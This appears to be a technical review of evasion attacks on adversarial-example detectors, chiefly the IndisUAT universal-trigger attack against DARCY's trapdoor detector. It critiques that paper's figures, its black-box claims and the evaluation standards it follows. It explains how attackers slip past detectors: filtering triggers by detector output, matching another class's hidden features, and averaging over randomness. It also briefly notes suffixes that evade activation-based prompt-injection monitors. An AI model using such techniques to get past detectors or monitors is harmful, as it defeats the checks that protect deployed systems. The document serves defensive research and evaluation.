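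That would not work, because cosine similarity ignores scale. Suppose the batch has two texts and the detector gives each a 0.1 probability of being adversarial. If a trigger raises both probabilities to 0.9, the detector flags both texts, but the cosine between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) is 1, so the trigger passes the filter. If another trigger raises only one of them, giving (0.1, 0.9), the cosine is 0.78 and the filter rejects it. The attacker would therefore keep the trigger that the detector catches more often.

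The filter makes sense if the detector returns a probability for each possible answer. For an ordinary text, the detector might return (0.9, 0.1), meaning 90% ordinary and 10% adversarial. If a trigger changes this to (0.1, 0.9), the cosine falls to 0.22 and the filter rejects the trigger. For the same text, a threshold of 0.8 accepts a trigger as long as the adversarial probability stays below about 0.48, which is very close to where a detector would start to flag the text.

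DARCY's public code gives some support to this reading. In the sample run, the detector's training data falls into three groups, of 1,229, 614 and 614 texts. These are presumably the ordinary texts and the texts with trapdoors for each of the two classes, so the detector probably returns three probabilities. Peng and colleagues may instead have compared hidden features inside the detector, since they often refer to the features at its "detection layer". Three probabilities or hidden features would explain the results better than a list of single probabilities, because a filter that ignored scale probably wouldn't reduce detection as much as IndisUAT did.

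### Results against DARCY

The experiments used five trapdoors and the same four datasets as Le and colleagues. The table compares IndisUAT with ordinary triggers. The accuracy figures are for the classifier alone, before the detector removes anything.

| Classifier, data | Accuracy: no attack | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: IndisUAT | TPR / FPR: ordinary | TPR / FPR: IndisUAT | AUC: ordinary | AUC: IndisUAT |
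|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, MR | 77.7% | 0.0% | 24.5% | 100.0% / 7.9% | 36.1% / 19.6% | 0.961 | 0.583 |
| RNN, SJ | 89.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 94.0% / 9.3% | 48.5% / 10.3% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| RNN, SST | 78.3% | 0.8% | 36.9% | 94.3% / 29.0% | 53.5% / 50.9% | 0.826 | 0.513 |
| RNN, AG | 85.9% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 100.0% / 41.3% | 28.6% / 11.6% | 0.794 | 0.585 |
| CNN, MR | 75.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.5% / 7.9% | 1.7% / 3.2% | 0.958 | 0.492 |
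| CNN, SJ | 86.8% | 0.0% | 12.1% | 99.8% / 13.7% | 9.2% / 10.1% | 0.930 | 0.496 |
| CNN, SST | 76.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% / 7.2% | 8.2% / 3.4% | 0.964 | 0.524 |
| CNN, AG | 84.8% | 0.0% | 33.2% | 100.0% / 8.9% | 6.4% / 8.3% | 0.955 | 0.491 |
| BERT, MR | 81.1% | 64.4% | 15.5% | 91.7% / 13.0% | 49.8% / 30.5% | 0.894 | 0.597 |
| BERT, SJ | 93.1% | 85.4% | 49.3% | 85.0% / 26.5% | 57.6% / 56.9% | 0.792 | 0.504 |
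| BERT, SST | 80.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.4% / 1.6% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 0.946 | 0.500 |
| BERT, AG | 88.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 91.1% / 27.5% | 32.4% / 13.1% | 0.818 | 0.596 |

For the CNN, IndisUAT evades the detector almost completely. The detector's AUC is close to chance level (0.5) on all four datasets, and on MR it flags attacked reviews less often than ordinary ones. The attack also reduces the classifier's accuracy on MR to 0.7%.

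An attack succeeds only if the classifier gets the text wrong and the detector passes it. The paper doesn't report how often both happened, but if its separate figures cover the same texts, they give a minimum. On MR, the CNN got 99.3% of the attacked reviews wrong and the detector passed 98.3%, so at least 97.6% met both conditions. On AG News the same calculation gives at least 60%, although the classifier would have made some of these errors without a trigger.

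On the Subjectivity data, the detector for the recurrent network still flagged 48.5% of the attacked sentences, along with 10.3% of the ordinary ones. Between 44% and 52% of the attacked sentences must have fooled the classifier and passed the detector, compared with 6% for ordinary triggers. The detector's alarms would also be of little use to an operator, because only about one in 213 would be real in the earlier example of 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs.

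Avoiding detection weakens the attack. In all eight tests on the recurrent network and the CNN, the ordinary trigger reduced accuracy more than IndisUAT did. The accuracy gap is small for the CNN on MR but reaches 44 points for the recurrent network on AG News. The paper's claim that IndisUAT leaves these two networks with lower accuracy than the other attacks do is true only of the three word-replacement attacks tested. Those attacks could replace at most three words per text and usually left accuracy above 50%.

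On two datasets, IndisUAT lowered BERT's accuracy much further than the ordinary search did, even though the ordinary search has no detector to avoid. Accuracy fell to 15.5% with IndisUAT and 64.4% with the ordinary search on MR, and to 49.3% and 85.4% on Subjectivity. The ordinary search must have missed much better triggers, which Subhash and colleagues had shown to exist for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Peng and colleagues' baseline for BERT was therefore probably weak, and the high detection rates reported for its triggers may not apply to well-made ordinary triggers.

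### When the detector flags everything

On SST with BERT, the detector flagged every text, with or without a trigger. This made the detector useless, but the attack did not evade it. Peng and colleagues write that IndisUAT lowered the TPR for BERT by at least 27.4% on all datasets, but on SST the TPR rose from 89.4% to 100%.

As in the word-replacement tests, the false positive rate changes with the attack. For this detector it is 1.6% in the test with ordinary triggers and 100% in the test with IndisUAT. For the recurrent network on AG News it falls from 41.3% to 11.6%. This may be because Peng and colleagues trained a new detector for each attack or measured false alarms on different texts. The results are averages over at least five runs, so the rates near 50% for BERT on the Subjectivity data and for the recurrent network on SST could also come from combining runs in which the detector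 flagged almost nothing with runs in which it flagged almost everything.

The ordinary-trigger figures for BERT on SST may come from a different study. The same TPR, FPR and AUC appear to the last digit in *Detecting Universal Trigger's Adversarial Attack with Honeypot* (2020), an early version of the DARCY paper. Nearly all the other results also fit the AUC formula for yes-or-no detectors, but this row reports 0.946 where the formula gives 0.939. If Peng and colleagues copied the row, the 1.6% and the 100% come from two different detectors.

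These problems make the change in TPR a poor measure of evasion. According to the abstract, IndisUAT reduced the TPR for the recurrent network by at least 40.8%. That figure comes from SST, where the FPR also rose by 22 points. The detector's AUC was close to that of guessing in seven of the twelve tests and somewhat higher in the other five.

The paper also shows two-dimensional maps of the CNN's features on MR. Texts with ordinary triggers form a separate group, while texts with IndisUAT triggers mix with trigger-free texts. Groups that overlap on such a map can still be separate in the full set of features, so the detector's 1.7% TPR is better evidence that it couldn't distinguish IndisUAT texts from trigger-free ones.

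### The triggers and the correct label

The attacker chose from a vocabulary of 330,000 words, compared with 19,000 in the earlier examples. About 126,000 came from the four datasets, and the paper describes the rest as "randomly produced". Every word in the vocabulary has an embedding from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors, so most of the rest are probably real words drawn at random from GloVe. The attacker therefore had many words to choose from that neither the classifier nor the detector had seen in training.

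Peng and colleagues argue that IndisUAT triggers are hard to notice because they barely change a text's meaning. They measured this with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. On AG News and the Subjectivity data, similarity to the original texts was between 0.85 and 0.93 with an IndisUAT trigger, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 with DARCY's trapdoors. This is the wrong comparison, since trapdoors appear only in the defender's training data and don't need to get past a filter. A comparison with ordinary triggers would have shown whether IndisUAT triggers are harder to notice.

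High similarity also doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. One of the paper's examples adds the harmless nonsense "wolken mitzi cops" to a sentence from a film plot. Another adds "crap generic depiction" to a factual sentence about a Steven Soderbergh film, with a similarity of 0.92. That trigger might reasonably change a reader's judgment of whether the text is objective, or whether it is positive. The paper reports no check by human readers, so some of the lost accuracy may come from texts whose correct label had changed.

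### Whether the attack is black-box

Peng and colleagues describe IndisUAT as a black-box attack that doesn't need access to gradients, but their pseudocode contradicts this. It lists the detector and the classifier as inputs, uses the classifier's gradient to propose words, and runs every candidate trigger through the detector. They also concede that the attacker needs the detector when they write that the attack transfers well to black-box defences if "the information of the detector is fully obtained".

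Like every universal trigger, a finished IndisUAT trigger works without access to any model, but this doesn't help an attacker who hasn't found one yet.

IndisUAT therefore belongs to Le and colleagues' oracle scenario, in which their own attack used the detector in much the same way. Peng and colleagues omit that attack from their account of earlier work. They mention only two attacks on DARCY, one that skips the best candidates and one that builds a surrogate detector, and say that both fail once DARCY has more than about five trapdoors.

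DARCY's public code includes an option for the oracle attack, so a direct comparison would have been easy. Without one, it is unclear whether the cosine filter works better than rejecting triggers that the detector flags.

IndisUAT needs slightly less access than the full oracle scenario allows. It never uses the detector's gradient, so an attacker who has the classifier could run it by sending texts to the detector and reading its numerical output. An attacker who saw only whether the service blocked a text might be able to use a cruder version, keeping triggers that got most of a batch through. But each rejected trigger would cause the detector to flag texts across the batch, and an operator might notice.

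An attacker without access to the detector would have to use a surrogate. When Le and colleagues tried this, DARCY with five trapdoors still caught most of the attacks. IndisUAT might do better with a surrogate because it searches for triggers that leave the output nearly unchanged, which may give it more room for error. Peng and colleagues don't report testing this, although such a test would have supported their black-box claim far better than the experiments they ran.

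The "black-box" results in the IndisUAT paper's abstract measure whether triggers transfer between models without a DARCY detector. For natural language inference, one-word triggers were found by searching on ESIM, then used on the other two models from the 2019 experiments, DA and DA with ELMo. "Aunts" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.5% for ESIM, from 90.4% to 1.5% for DA, and from 92.5% to 1.7% for DA with ELMo. On contradiction pairs, the average loss was only 9 to 13 points. Both findings resemble those of Wallace and colleagues for ordinary triggers, so they add little about how to evade a detector.

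Peng and colleagues measure a weakness that Le and colleagues had already conceded. They show that a defender using a CNN could lose nearly all protection while the attack remained strong, and that the loss is smaller with a recurrent network. They also measure the drawbacks of continuing to add trapdoors.

### The cost of more trapdoors

Le and colleagues had expected extra trapdoors to reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat, and when Peng and colleagues planted 50 in the CNN, its accuracy fell by 34.64%.

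The paper doesn't specify which dataset this figure refers to or whether it is in percentage points. On MR, where the CNN's ordinary accuracy was 75.5%, a fall of 34.64 points would leave 41%, worse than guessing between two classes. A relative fall of 34.64% would leave 49%, about the same as guessing. On the Subjectivity data, the two readings give 52% and 57%. On any of the two-class tasks, defending the classifier this way would make it useless or nearly useless.

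With 20 trapdoors in BERT, IndisUAT still reduced accuracy by 38.2% on MR and 37.8% on the Subjectivity data, and the TPR by 53.1% and 31.9%. With five trapdoors, the attack had reduced accuracy by 65.6 and 43.8 points and the TPR by 41.9 and 27.4 points. The extra trapdoors seem to have limited the loss of accuracy, but they didn't make detection more resistant to the attack. Peng and colleagues conclude that a defender can't defeat IndisUAT by adding trapdoors, which seems right for the CNN. The evidence for BERT is weaker, since they also found that the number of trapdoors had much less effect on it.

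### Adversarially trained classifiers

Peng and colleagues also ran IndisUAT on classifiers hardened by adversarial training with FreeLB or one of two related methods, PGD and FreeAT. These two differ from FreeLB mainly in how they choose the shifts in the word embeddings and how much computation they need. None of the three methods adds a detector. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under IndisUAT. Without the attack, their accuracy was between 84% and 95%.

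| Classifier, data | No adversarial training | PGD | FreeAT | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, SJ | 7.7% | 61.5% | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| CNN, SJ | 12.1% | 35.7% | 48.0% | 29.5% |
| BERT, SJ | 48.8% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 44.1% |
| RNN, AG | 52.6% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| CNN, AG | 26.2% | 59.6% | 54.2% | 42.5% |
| BERT, AG | 32.9% | 44.6% | 58.5% | 19.4% |

Adversarial training raised the accuracy of the two smaller networks under attack by 16 to 59 points, though the paper emphasises that the attack still lowered the accuracy of the protected classifiers by 6.8 to 68.1 points. On AG News, the recurrent network lost fewer than 9 points with any of the three methods. DARCY's detector caught only 28.6% of the attacks on a recurrent network with the same data. Adversarial training also leaves no separate detector for an attacker to obtain.

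BERT benefited much less. All three methods slightly lowered its accuracy under attack on the Subjectivity data, and FreeLB lowered it by more than 13 points on AG News.

The gains for the smaller networks may overstate how well a defender would be protected. Peng and colleagues don't say whether they searched for new triggers on each protected classifier or reused triggers from an unprotected one. If they reused them, some of the apparent protection comes from poor transfer, and a new search would probably do more damage. They also don't explain which detector the triggers had to pass during the search when the classifier had none.

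### Conflicting figures and missing code

Both sets of results include the unprotected classifiers' accuracy under IndisUAT, but the figures don't always match. They are identical for the recurrent network on both datasets and for the CNN on the Subjectivity data. On AG News, however, BERT's accuracy is 62.7% in the tests against DARCY and 32.9% in the comparison with adversarial training, while the CNN's is 33.2% and 26.2%, respectively.

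These might be separate runs or separate models, since the ordinary accuracies also differ by up to 1.3 points. However, separate runs would probably not match to the last digit in three cases and differ by 30 points in another. Depending on which figure is used, the attack lowers BERT's accuracy by either 25 or 56 points. The text reports a loss of at least 27.3% for BERT on every dataset, but the fall from 88.0% to 62.7% is only 25.3 points. An accuracy of 60.7% would fit the text, so 62.7% may be a misprint.

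The code would answer most of these questions, but it doesn't seem to be available. Peng and colleagues promise in the introduction to release it after publication and say in the appendix that they already have, but the link there is an empty placeholder. They posted the paper on 5 September 2024, and by February 2026 its public record still listed only that first version and no journal or conference. They also don't give the number of candidate words at each step, so an exact replication isn't possible from the description alone.

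There seems to be no independent replication of IndisUAT and no reply from DARCY's makers. Later work on triggers has mostly been on other topics, such as the more natural triggers and retraining that Arockiaraj and colleagues studied in 2026. A replication could start from the DARCY code that Le and colleagues released, which includes the oracle attack that IndisUAT most resembles.

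## Why the evasions succeed and what a fair test of a detector requires

Attackers used quite different searches to evade LID, image trapdoors and DARCY, but most of the evasions have the same explanation. A detector that uses hidden features can't separate two inputs with the same features, and an attacker partly controls those features. How much control the attacker has depends on the data, and may differ between text and images.

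### The most that any detector can achieve

Suppose a detector reads only a feature vector z and flags an input when z falls in some set A. Let P_adv be the distribution of z over attacked inputs and P_ord its distribution over ordinary ones. Then

TPR = P_adv(A) and FPR = P_ord(A)

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event:

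TV = max over C of | P_adv(C) − P_ord(C) |

Falling in A is one such event, so

TPR − FPR ≤ TV

Shan and colleagues used the same distance in their second theorem to compare the defender's images with the attacker's. A new threshold or a better-trained detector network can't exceed this limit, because it only changes the set A. A detector that decides partly at random can't either, because its rates are averages over several such sets.

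A feature with three possible values shows how the limit works:

| Feature value | Ordinary inputs | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Against the standard attack, flagging high values catches 60% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary inputs. Flagging medium values as well raises these rates to 90% and 40%. The difference is 50 points in both cases, which corresponds to a total variation distance (TV) of 0.5. The adaptive attacker moves most attacks to values that ordinary inputs have, which reduces the TV to 0.1. Flagging high values then catches only 20% of attacks while still flagging 10% of ordinary inputs, and no other rule gives a larger difference.

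The limit set by the total variation (TV) is too loose at low false positive rates. The detector could reach a false positive rate of 1% by flagging a random tenth of the inputs with high values, but it would then catch only 6% of the standard attacks, far below the TV limit of 51%. High values are only six times as common among attacks as among ordinary inputs, and this ratio matters more than the TV when the false positive rate is low.

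Since the TPR can't exceed FPR + TV at any threshold, the AUC can't exceed 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. A measured result therefore also sets a minimum for the TV distance. Carlini reduced the trapdoor detector's AUC to 0.02, so a defender who reversed the test would have had an AUC of 0.98, which requires a TV of at least 0.8. Those images evaded the detector even though their features were distributed very differently from those of ordinary images. The triggers in *Bypassing DARCY Defense* weren't always "indistinguishable" either. For the recurrent network on the Subjectivity data, the TPR of 48.5% and FPR of 10.3% imply a TV of at least 0.38. For the CNN on MR, the two rates are nearly equal, but another detector using the same features might still have separated the texts.

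This comparison should use ordinary inputs that get the same label as the attacked inputs. Suppose half of all ordinary reviews are negative and every attacked review has the features of an ordinary negative one. The total variation (TV) distance between attacked reviews and all ordinary reviews is then 0.5, but the distance between attacked reviews and ordinary negative reviews is zero. A detector can exploit the 0.5 distance only by flagging everything that the classifier labels negative.

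### Why an attack can fool both parts at once

An input can fool a classifier and also evade a detector that uses the same hidden features. Let h(x) be those features, taken from the last hidden layer. Suppose an attacked positive review x′ has the same features as some ordinary negative review s, so that h(x′) = h(s). The classifier then labels x′ negative, and the detector gives it the same score as s. Those features are unusual for a positive review, but neither the classifier nor the detector is given the true label. An attacker who matches the features of s therefore needs no separate objective to evade the detector.

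Matching the hidden features of the original class would conflict with the attack's goal of changing the label. If h(x′) = h(x), where x is the unaltered positive review, the detector passes x′, but the classifier still labels it positive.

The argument also applies to a detector that reads an earlier layer, because the network computes every later layer from that one. But matching is harder there because early layers keep more of the input. A text classifier's first layer holds the word embeddings, and only the same words produce the same values in it.

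*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) used this idea against several image defences. One detector added random noise to an image and checked whether the class scores changed more than usual. Its makers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues adjusted each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% when it combined ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. Standard attacks had been easy to catch because their images, unlike ordinary ones, end up either very close to the class boundary, where noise flips the label, or at abnormally high confidence.

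The attacks on trapdoors and related detectors differ in what they compare:

- The 2017 attack on the density detector raised the image's density among training images with the target label.
- Carlini compared the attacked image with the trapdoor signature and moved away from it, with nothing to keep it near ordinary images.
- He and colleagues moved the attacked image toward the average features of ordinary images in the target class.
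- IndisUAT compares the detector's outputs for texts with and without the trigger, and the texts come from outside the target class.

IndisUAT appears to compare the altered text with texts from outside the target class, which conflicts with the attack's goal of moving the text into that class. The attack can still work because it compares the detector's outputs rather than the classifier's features. A good detector labels both positive and negative reviews "ordinary", so its output can stay the same while the features move from one class to the other. If the attack instead compares hidden features that still encode the class, a high similarity threshold would keep the text in its original class. That might explain some of the strength the attack loses. The paper's method section collects texts from outside the target class, but its appendix describes matching the target class. Anyone who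 rebuilds the attack with hidden features should use texts from the target class.

Universal suffixes have also evaded detectors that read a language model's activations, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).

Feature matching can be harder when the classifier has had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it is hard to give an image the class scores of another class against such a classifier. A detector may therefore hold up better if the classifier it protects is already robust.

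### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general connection between the two tasks. Take a classifier with a detector, and suppose that it labels an input x correctly without an alarm. Suppose also that for every input within a distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Such a system is robust at distance ε. It can be turned into a classifier that never raises an alarm and is robust at distance ε/2:

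1. Run the system on the received input x̂. If there is no alarm, output its label.
2. If there is an alarm, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that raises none, and output the label of that input.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. A search within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that raises no alarm always succeeds, because x is such an input. Any other input it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x, where every input that raises no alarm has the correct label.

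This classifier is impractical because the search would take far too long on real images. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. A claim to detect changes of 8 brightness levels therefore deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to classify correctly under changes of 4.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. The LID results implied at least 99% accuracy on handwritten digits under attack, where the best available classifier reached 72%. The Mahalanobis results implied at least 81% on CIFAR-10, where the best reached 59%. Another detector reportedly worked against changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker allowed to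 make changes that large could often substitute a real image of the other digit. These comparisons don't prove that a detector fails, but they indicate which results to distrust before anyone has written an attack.

The proof requires a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that the size of an adversarial patch, a block of altered pixels, doesn't qualify, because two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single small patch could make. "At most three inserted words" doesn't qualify either, because insertions can turn the original review into the attacked one but can't reverse the change. Counting both insertions and deletions would give a proper distance. But to produce a classifier that withstands any three edits, the theorem would then require a detector that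 withstands any six, and six edits can easily turn a positive review into a negative one.

A simpler argument works for triggers that always come at the start of a text. Suppose a detector flags every text with a misleading prefix of up to three words and passes the original texts, which the classifier labels correctly. When the detector flags a text, the service can delete words from the front, one at a time, until the detector passes it. The service never deletes more than the trigger, because the detector passes the original text. If the detector passes the text sooner, the remaining prefix isn't misleading, so the label is correct. The service therefore gets the correct label within four runs for any prefix of up to three words.

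At its best on SST, DARCY caught all of a novice attacker's triggers with fewer than 1% false alarms. If it could do this for every prefix, the classifier would keep nearly its full accuracy under attack. Yet 100 rounds of adversarial training on SST reached only 48.8% accuracy. The gap suggests that the novice's triggers were unusually easy to catch, and the oracle attack supports this.

### What favours the defender

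An attacker who uses a trigger has much less freedom than one who alters pixels. A small colour image has 3,072 values to adjust, whereas a trigger has three words, and the same three must work on hundreds of texts. This constraint helps the defender, but not reliably. IndisUAT lost much of its strength against the recurrent network on AG News when it had to avoid the detector, but almost none against the CNN on MR. An attacker also doesn't need the trigger to get past the detector every time.

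The evidence for secrecy is better. DARCY with five or more trapdoors caught most attacks by attackers who had to build their own detector. But an imitation of the image density detector was as useful to the attacker as the original. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) follows the long-standing rule in security that the attacker knows how the system works, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends adaptive tests for the same reason. The rule allows a secret key, and DARCY's trapdoor words could serve as one. It is still unclear whether a determined attacker who has the classifier could recover enough of them, and Le and colleagues tried only a fairly repetitive search.

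Randomness makes a single attempt less likely to succeed. In Shan and colleagues' tests, sampling the hidden features cut the oracle attack's success to about 40%. But if each attempt draws a new sample and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who sends the same image three times has about a 78% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers can also average over the randomness. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. The original attack left the model with 35% accuracy, and averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions lowered this to 15%.

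*Obfuscated Gradients* argues that an adaptive attack on a modified defence has to take the modification into account. Replacing a detector may disable triggers already in circulation, but their failure is no evidence that new triggers would fail.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that several defences against patches survive adaptive tests, and attributes this partly to complex or random components that make the attack hard to optimise. Such protection can disappear when someone finds a better way to search for attacks. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that deliberately made its gradients useless. Its makers had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when it was combined with adversarial training. Averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of each image reduced that accuracy to 0.16%.

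The patch study also offers a more promising reason, which is that some detectors rely on properties a patch needs to work. A trigger has one such property, since deleting it restores the original prediction. The token-removal detector by Chen and colleagues comes close to using this property. It raised many false alarms on short reviews, probably because a single word often decides their label too. But an attacker can't remove the property without giving up the attack, though they can change hidden features and keep the attack working.

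The best recent evidence that a defender can make evasion harder comes from work on images. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, on attacks aimed at it. The verifier takes the image itself as input and flags it if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 39% to 47% of attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8 levels. A simplified Mahalanobis detector and a detector based on hidden activations never caught more than 1.4% of attacks that targeted them. Without training on attacks, the verifier's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

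Matching the classifier's features isn't enough to fool the verifier, because the verifier computes its own features. It is in effect a second, more robust classifier, and this robustness lowers its ordinary accuracy (85.7% against 93.4% on CIFAR-10). It also passes Tramèr's check, because the CIFAR-10 results imply about 30% accuracy under changes of 4 levels, well below the 79% that the best classifier had reached by 2021.

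The verifier did much worse against an attack that limited the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. It caught fewer than 3% of these attacks on two datasets but 62% on STL-10. Image size may explain much of this difference. Changing every value in a small CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a total change of about 1.7 on the scale used, so the new limit of 3.0 allowed larger changes. In a full-size STL-10 image, the same change per value adds up to about 5.2, so the new limit was stricter.

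The verifier missed more than half of the attacks even when they kept to the per-pixel limit used in its training. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if it can be broken with a day's computing on ordinary hardware. That standard suits a safety-critical system, but a spam filter may benefit from any measure that makes each message more expensive to send.

### What a fair test requires

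Testing against an adaptive attack isn't enough if the attack is poor. Tramèr and colleagues got around 13 defences, almost all of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks. A common fault in those tests was a loss function that could improve without making the attack more successful. One defence had a separate detector for each class, but only the detector for the predicted class could flag an input. The original attack raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes, so much of the optimisation was wasted. With a corrected loss, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%.

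For attacks on single inputs, *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends running several attacks and counting the most successful one for each input. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, this method gives an accuracy under attack of 0% instead of 50%. A universal trigger must be the same for every text, so the fair equivalent is to report the most damaging of several triggers.

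A study should also state what access the attacker has to the classifier and to the detector, and how many queries the attacker can make. A single label such as "black-box" can't describe an attack like IndisUAT, which needs access to both. In the web-agent benchmark, the adaptive attacker knows how the defence works but not its weights, and has up to ten rounds of queries. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) sets a good example by using only attackers who know the defence and naming the one defence for which this wasn't possible.

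Evaluations should report both AUC and the TPR at a fixed FPR. Against the total-change attack on house-number images, the verifier had a respectable AUC of 0.72 but caught only 2.4% of the attacks at an FPR of 5%. Flagging 5% of images at random would have caught about twice as many. For comparing defences, *SoK* (2025), a study of backdoor defences, recommends tuning each one equally and reporting standard deviations over several runs.

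Finally, the attack must not change an input's correct label. A strict limit on pixel changes usually ensures this for images, but with text someone has to read the altered texts to check.

| Test | Attack aimed at the detector | Attacker's access stated | TPR at a fixed FPR | Correct label protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image trapdoors, makers' tests | Yes, but the strong attacks came late | Yes | Yes, at 2% and 5% | Mostly, by small pixel changes |
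| Image trapdoors, 2020 attack | Yes | Yes | Yes, at 10% | Yes, by a pixel limit |
| Image trapdoors, 2021 attack | Yes | Yes | Yes, at 5% and 50% | Yes, by a pixel limit |
| DARCY, makers' tests | Yes | Yes, for six attackers | No, the FPR varied | No, readers rated only readability |
| IndisUAT against DARCY | Yes | Contradictory | No, the FPR ran from 3% to 100% | No, only sentence similarity |
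| Image verifier, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at 1% and 5% | Yes for the pixel limit, less clearly for total change |

Both text studies fall short in the last two columns, but these gaps would take little work to fix. Researchers retesting DARCY could set the threshold on ordinary texts before any attack and keep the same detector throughout. They could also report how many texts were both misclassified and unflagged, and ask a few people to label a sample with the trigger in place. The small datasets are a harder problem. A tenth of MR is about 1,070 reviews, so an FPR of 1% would be based on about 11 false alarms and could easily be off by half a percentage point.
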